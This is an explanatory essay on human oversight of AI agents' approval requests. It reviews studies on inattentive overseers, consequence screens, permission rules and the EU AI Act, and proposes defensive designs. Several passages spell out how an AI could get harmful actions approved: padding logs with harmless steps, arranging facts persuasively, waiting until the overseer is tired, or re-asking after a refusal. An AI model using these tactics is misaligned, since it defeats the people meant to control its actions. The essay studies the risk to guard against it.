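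**The overseer's attention is limited.** The evidence for this premise is strong. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission to run its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one requested command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

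Anthropic, which makes the agent, published these figures to support its decision to replace most such requests with an automatic check. The testers also had no project at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Still, the result is far below the 45% of unsafe requests that Hossain's volunteers refused even with the short description. One likely reason is that half the requests in Hossain's study were unsafe, which gave people grounds to expect trouble.

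Reading everything can take too long. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, which leaves less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

More time would not solve the whole problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent as it wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They were paying attention, but to the wrong things, so the premise should cover limits of understanding as well as attention.

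A persuasive layout can change fewer decisions when the overseer is very inattentive, because such an overseer already approves most dangerous requests. If an overseer refuses only 13.6% of dangerous commands, the layout could win approval for at most another 13.6%. With the log in Hossain's study, people refused 67.5% of unsafe requests, so a persuasive layout could have changed far more decisions. An ideal reasoner would not be swayed by the layout. The AI therefore gains most from controlling the presentation when the overseer is careful enough to refuse many requests but not careful enough to reconstruct the case from the record.

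**The AI chooses the arrangement** because people build systems that way, and they could build them differently. In Hossain's study, the researchers designed all four screens. Mitchell and colleagues complain that current agents present their own processing "on their own terms", which leaves the person to adapt. An agent also has some control over a log it cannot edit, because it decides the order of its actions. It could put a dozen harmless steps between copying the invoice rows and asking to send the file.

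In Hossain's study, people who saw the log approved 20 of 60 unsafe requests in the 12-step tasks and 19 of 60 in the shorter ones, so the figures do not show that such padding would work. But a 12-step log is short for an agent that works for hours, and the researchers had not inserted any steps to distract people.

**The decision depends on the arrangement.** The comparison between the log and the consequence screen gives this premise only weak support, because its interval includes the possibility of no effect. Other experiments support it better. Rewording a complete description of a gamble shifted choices by 10 points, and an AI stock adviser changed people's rankings using evidence they could already see. Those studies measured preferences between acceptable options, whereas an approval decision can be plainly wrong. The premise is probably true of approval decisions too, but nobody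 has measured how much a deliberately misleading layout could increase unsafe approvals when the full record is available.

The argument therefore shows only that an overseer who sees every fact can still decide badly, and that whoever arranges the facts has some influence over the decision. The claim that an AI could use this influence to get any action approved needs much more evidence. The argument also assumes that the AI controls the arrangement, which its designers can prevent.

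### How arrangement helps the reader

The fourth premise has a hopeful side, because an arrangement that affects decisions can also improve them. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) explain how two presentations can have the same content without being equally useful. They call two representations computationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each from the other and can draw the same conclusions from both with similar speed and ease. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points fail the second condition, because a reader can see the curve's peak on the graph but must search for it in the table.

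Their account divides the work into search, recognition and inference. In a list, the facts needed for one conclusion may be far apart, and finding them takes longer as the list grows. A diagram can put those facts next to each other. The consequence screen does much the same for an approval request. In the invoice example, a person reading the log has to find the entry about raw rows, recognise that it matters, and connect it with the file that the agent now wants to send. The consequence screen shows that connection, so the person only has to compare it with the user's instruction.

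Removing all influence of presentation is not a sensible aim, because even a log in time order is an arrangement, and it may be a poor one for the decision at hand. An overseer who read only raw records would be safer from manipulative summaries but would lose the help of good ones. Hossain's results suggest that this loss could be real, but they don't establish it.

But saving work does not always improve judgment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display for an agent's completed tasks. It listed the task's requirements, put green ticks next to those the agent had apparently met, and linked each requirement to the relevant step. Twelve people used both this display and the ordinary one, with about five minutes to judge each answer.

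Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one, a difference well within chance. When people correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The ticks followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement it had wrongly judged as met also got a tick. With 12 people, even the difference in confidence is uncertain, but it shows how a display could lead people to accept mistakes more quickly and with less doubt.

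Hossain and colleagues recognise the same danger in their own design, since reviewers who rely on a statement of the consequence may approve an unsafe request if that statement is wrong. They linked every statement to the recorded steps behind it so that reviewers could check it, but they did not test whether reviewers would catch a false one. The lower rate of unsafe approvals has therefore been shown only for accurate statements.

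### A thousand decisions and a single one

If the raw gap of 8.3 percentage points were real and applied elsewhere, overseers would approve about 325 of every 1,000 unsafe requests with the log and 242 with the consequence screen. The adjusted interval runs from 197 fewer unsafe approvals per 1,000 with the consequence screen to 38 more.

The comparison also depends on how many requests are safe. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, 1,000 unsafe requests come with 99,000 safe ones. At the rates in the study, overseers would deny about 1,650 more safe requests with the consequence screen than with the log, or roughly 20 for each extra unsafe request they stopped. They would also save about 150 hours of reading. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe action does. These figures are only illustrative, because people who rarely see an unsafe request would probably approve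 more requests of both kinds.

We can infer much less about any single case from the average. A gap of 8.3 points could mean that the log makes every unsafe request slightly more likely to get through, or that the arrangement makes no difference to eleven requests in twelve and completely decides the outcome of the twelfth. If the second explanation is right, an AI that could identify the requests affected by the arrangement would have almost total control over whether they were approved.

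Judging by Hossain's data, the effect may vary, but the groups are too small to be sure. When a violation depended on connections across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how sensitive data passed through several files, so the consequence screen may fail in the complicated cases where an overseer most needs help.

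An AI trying to get one harmful action approved could also improve on the odds of an average request by waiting until the overseer was tired, choosing an action whose danger is hard to see, or asking again after a refusal. If each attempt had the same independent chance of approval as in the study, the chance of at least one approval in four attempts would be 79% with the log and 67% with the consequence screen. A real overseer would probably become suspicious after the first refusal, but a system that sends each request to a different person would lose that protection. Showing each reviewer the earlier refusals would restore some of it.

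The average could instead exaggerate the danger in a decisive case. Formal models of persuasion predict that wording has little effect when the shared evidence is conclusive, and an organisation may assign its most careful people to its most dangerous decisions. But conclusive evidence helps only if the overseer takes it in. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of obviously dangerous commands, so overseers may miss even an obvious danger.

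### Who should control the presentation

The simplest safeguard is to stop the AI from choosing the layout. An organisation can fix a format in advance, with the user's instruction quoted in full, then the exact action, its main consequences, and links to the evidence. The AI then cannot put a weakness at the bottom of one report and at the top of another. The organisation can also require both frames for every important figure.

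Even with a fixed format, the AI may still write the text in each box, name the files, and decide how to divide a task into requests. A program that takes these details from an independent record leaves the AI fewer choices, though a language model doing that job could add its own slant. Fixed formats also suit the cases their designers foresaw. If the most important fact in a new case has no box of its own, the format may hide it as effectively as a manipulative summary would.

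It also matters who designs the format. A company that sells an agent benefits when the agent works for long periods without interruption. Anthropic, for example, reports that teams and businesses using its automatic check complete about 25% more code changes. Such a company also suffers when its agent does damage, so it may still design an excellent screen, but an organisation that would bear most of the harm has a clearer reason to choose a format that makes refusal easy. The organisation could also test formats by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and counting how many people refuse it.

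Users currently have few options. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval very often or to rely on automatic reviewers whose decisions users could hardly inspect or control.

Users can also decide before the AI makes its request, when the way it is presented can't affect their decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. Some participants were asked to approve each action separately. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money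 or deleting something.

The people who set rules blocked fewer of the excessive actions, by 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), mainly because most of their rules sent the decision back to an approval screen. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead did so because the person then approved them. Setting rules in advance can protect people from persuasive presentation only if the rules settle whether an action goes ahead. People may have good reason to choose "ask", since they can't foresee every case, but an organisation can reserve "never" for the few actions it would not want anyone to approve in a hurry.

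### Judging before seeing the AI's account

An overseer can also look at the evidence and record a provisional decision before reading the AI's assessment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people are more likely to agree with an AI when they see its decision before forming their own.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) provides some evidence on how a recommendation affects judgment. Benk and Miller gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying the theme was present, so their mistakes shifted towards false alarms.

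The people who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift, but the result is uncertain enough that they could have shifted about as much as those given a plain recommendation. They also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. A recommendation adds new information, so this was not a test of presentation alone. For approval screens, the results show that overall accuracy can stay the same while the kind of mistake people make changes. An overseer who approves more unsafe actions and denies fewer safe ones could be as accurate as before but do much more harm.

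People who make their own judgment before seeing an AI's can still be swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an independent estimate, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final answer. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, and they relied on it more under time pressure. Moving halfway can be reasonable. If the expert and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the average of their estimates is better than either. But an AI that deliberately gave a misleading figure would also move the expert halfway.

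Even if the first judgment doesn't prevent persuasion, it records what the overseer thought before seeing the AI's account. An organisation can then count how often overseers switch from refusal to approval after seeing the account, and have a second person review those cases. If the overseer switched because the AI pointed to a fact they had missed, the reviewer can check that fact. If no new fact or connection explains the change, the presentation probably does. This takes extra time, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse.

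### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an AI produces.

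The organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Faas and colleagues describe four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over one's own conduct, and the right intentions. Full visibility helps only with knowledge. The Act also addresses the power to intervene, and its requirement for support could cover the time and rest that careful attention needs.

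Article 14 does not specify the order or wording of the facts, or who should choose them. A layout that regularly misled overseers would be hard to reconcile with its requirements for effective oversight and correct interpretation. But a provider could meet the requirement on automation bias with training or a warning. A warning about biased search results reduced their influence on voters but did not remove it.

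These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that the EU postponed them in a law published on 24 July 2026, shortly before they were due to start in August. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. An agent that only reconciles invoices would usually fall outside both groups.

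Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum work. A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each wrongly approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only about 6% of those requests. They would both approve 24.2% if the same misleading layout led both to make mistakes in the same cases.
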